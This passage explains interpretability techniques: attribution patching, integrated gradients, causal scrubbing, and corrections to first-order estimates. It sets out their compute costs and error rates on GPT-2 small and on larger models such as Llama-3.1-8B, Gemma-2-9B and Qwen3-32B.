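Integrated gradients, which EAP-IG uses, account for the curvature by averaging the gradient along the path between the two inputs. In the example, resampling moves a from 1 to −1, and the gradient falls from 2 to −2, so its average is 0 and the estimated effect is 0. Mean ablation moves a from 1 to the mean activation of 0, where the average gradient along the path is 1 and the estimated effect is −1. Both estimates are exact, so they correctly distinguish resampling from mean ablation.

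Each contrast has its own path, however, so contrasts can no longer share a gradient. EAP-IG has two common versions. EAP-IG-inputs moves the whole input along the path and takes one forward and one backward pass per step. EAP-IG-activations moves the activations of one layer at a time, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers. With the five steps that Mueller and colleagues used, a contrast in GPT-2 small takes about 5 forward–backward passes with EAP-IG-inputs and 60 with EAP-IG-activations.

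Méloux and colleagues also tested a compromise that takes less computation, averaging the gradients from only the clean and corrupted runs. This is exact for y = a², and the clean gradient can still be shared across corrupted inputs, but the method can miss anything that happens only between the two ends of the path. The table below compares the approximate computation required for 1,000 clean inputs with 20 corrupted inputs each.

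| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of 32,491 edges | 650 million | 0 |
| EAP, new gradient for every contrast | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| EAP, shared gradient | 21,000 | 1,000 |
| Gradients from the clean and corrupted runs | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, five steps | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| EAP-IG-activations, five steps | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

### Causal scrubbing

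The amount of computation causal scrubbing needs depends on the hypothesis rather than the number of edges. The algorithm draws a separate input for every path through the interpretation, and one more at each node for its unimportant parents. If every node has three important parents and the interpretation is four levels deep, one scrubbed run combines 3⁴ = 81 inputs at the ends of the paths with 40 for the unimportant parents, or 121 in total. With six levels, the total is 1,093.

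Each of these inputs takes at most about one forward pass, since a branch computes only its own part of the network. The most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis checker combined up to 51 inputs in one run. Testing it on 2,000 scrubbed inputs could take about 100,000 passes, compared with 2,000 for measuring the model's ordinary loss. That is far less than patching every edge exactly, but every new or revised hypothesis needs its own test.

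Gradients don't reduce the computation for causal scrubbing in the same way. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each replacement separately, but causal scrubbing makes dozens of replacements at once and tests their combined effect, including how they interact.

Rare values require a larger dataset. If a share r of the dataset matches the reference input on a node's value, a random search checks 1/r inputs on average to find one replacement. Suppose a node of the interpretation records five independent features, each with ten equally likely values. Only one input in 100,000 then matches a given reference, so a dataset needs about two million inputs to offer 20 replacements. Sorting the dataset once by these values makes later draws fast, but it doesn't add matches. The search needs no runs of the network if a simple program can compute the features. If people or another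 model have to label them, the labeling could take more resources than the scrubbed runs.

### Screening first, exact patching second

Researchers can use EAP's fast gradient estimates to choose candidates, then run exact patching only on those. Kramár and colleagues verify each component in order of its estimated effect. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, a combination that improved on EAP alone in their docstring experiment.

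Suppose a researcher screens 32,491 edges on 1,000 contrasts and keeps 500 edges. The screen takes as much compute as 4,000 forward passes, and patching the 500 edges on every contrast takes another 500,000 passes. The total is about 1.6% of the compute needed to patch every edge on every contrast, and nearly all of it goes to patching the 500 edges.

In a variation on this design, a slow method starts from the results of a fast one. Arad and colleagues describe a competition entry that used EAP-IG scores as starting values for learning which edges to remove. For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, this second stage raised the average faithfulness across circuit sizes from 1.85 to 2.37, but the average gap from the ideal value of 1 stayed at 0.03. The new circuits therefore favoured the right answer more strongly but matched the full model no better.

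#### What the screen can miss

The second stage removes false positives, but it can't recover a component that the screen rejected. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of these misses.

The first is saturated attention. A head's attention to a position can be so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in its queries or keys has almost no effect, even if a large change would move it to the other extreme. When only one key changes, the attention weight is a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) of the attention score. At a score of 10, the weight is 0.99995 and its gradient is 0.000045. If patching lowers the score to −10, the weight falls by almost 1, but the first-order estimate is a fall of only 0.0009. Kramár and colleagues solve this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the computation that follows. For all queries and keys together, this takes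 less compute than two additional forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If these are 10 and −9, the total effect is 1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's gradient set to zero, and averaging the absolute estimates. For GPT-2 small, this adds 12 backward passes per contrast, or per clean input if contrasts share gradients.

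*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Exact patching ranked one Duplicate Token Head seventh, but the first-order estimate of its effect was 4.4 times too small and ranked it 27th. A screen based on that estimate would have needed to keep at least 27 heads to include it. Keeping more candidates than the final circuit needs is a simple precaution against such errors.

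Averaging can dilute the score of a component that matters on only one rare contrast type, so selecting the highest-scoring edges for each type separately and patching all of them is safer. This takes no extra gradient passes, because the researcher already has the scores for every contrast. With 25 contrast types and 50 edges from each, there would be at most 1,250 edges to patch.

A researcher can check for remaining misses by patching a random sample of the rejected edges exactly. If none of 299 sampled edges has an effect above the threshold, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all the rejected edges do. If there are 31,991 rejected edges, up to about 320 could still be misses. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random subsets of the rejected components together, so that each run tests many components, and use the results to put a statistical bound on the size of any missed effect.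 However, effects of opposite sign within a subset can cancel.

### Running times on larger models

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error in first-order estimates to the way later layers respond to a patch. They add a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes:

corrected score = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in activation, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. For y = a², H is 2. When a changes from 1 to −1, the estimate is −4 + 4 = 0, which equals the exact effect.

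On models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days with a separate ten-step path for every head, unlike EAP-IG-inputs, which scores all edges along one path. The number of passes can't explain the whole difference in GPU time, because by their count a five-step version of the correction, which they ran on Llama-3.1-8B, needs as many backward passes per head as ten-step integrated gradients.

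For the five most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error on indirect object identification from 20% to 4% of the range of exact effects, but the error on factual recall only from 53% to 49%.

Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the components that a reliability score flags. But that score contains the same second-order term as the correction, so computing it for every component takes about as much compute as correcting them all. Judging by pass count, exact patching also seems to take less compute than the correction for single heads, since it needs one forward pass per head and the correction needs two backward passes.

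The same two researchers and a colleague later developed a method that does rely on exact patching, described in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). They noticed that the errors of first-order estimates on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, so they patch a small, varied sample of neurons exactly and add the median error to the estimates for all unmeasured neurons. They make 256 exact measurements per layer in total, and use those left after the sample on the neurons with the largest estimates.

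In three models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, this gave errors 11% to 26% lower than using the same running time to check only the largest estimates. The next table shows the time per layer and prompt in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. The last two columns show what it took to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect by checking only the largest estimates.

| Task | Error with correction | Time with correction | Exact checks needed without it | Time without it |
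|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.94% | 2.1 s | 2,416 | 16.4 s |
| Factual recall | 1.20% | 1.3 s | 5,664 | 21.8 s |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.71% | 1.3 s | 32 | 0.4 s |

The correction saved a lot of time on indirect object identification. On subject-verb agreement, 32 checks were enough, so the correction wasted time. On factual recall, it was fast but missed the 1% target.

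In Qwen3-32B, the method took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds per layer for each prompt. If all 64 layers took this long, 1,000 contrasts would take 63 to 116 hours on the same hardware. Screening neurons in a large model is therefore feasible, but repeating it for many contrast types would still take a lot of compute.

Zhang and colleagues found that the first-order estimate for a given head is often wrong in the same direction on many prompts of one task, so averaging over more contrasts doesn't remove the error. They measured the effects of some heads exactly on a few prompts, then added each head's average error (the exact effect minus the estimate) to its average estimate on later prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On indirect object identification in one of those models, it increased the error by 52%,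 probably because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimated effects were large. Where the correction helped, they project that it would make up for the extra computation after 500 to 2,700 prompts, so a study with 1,000 contrasts might be too small to benefit.
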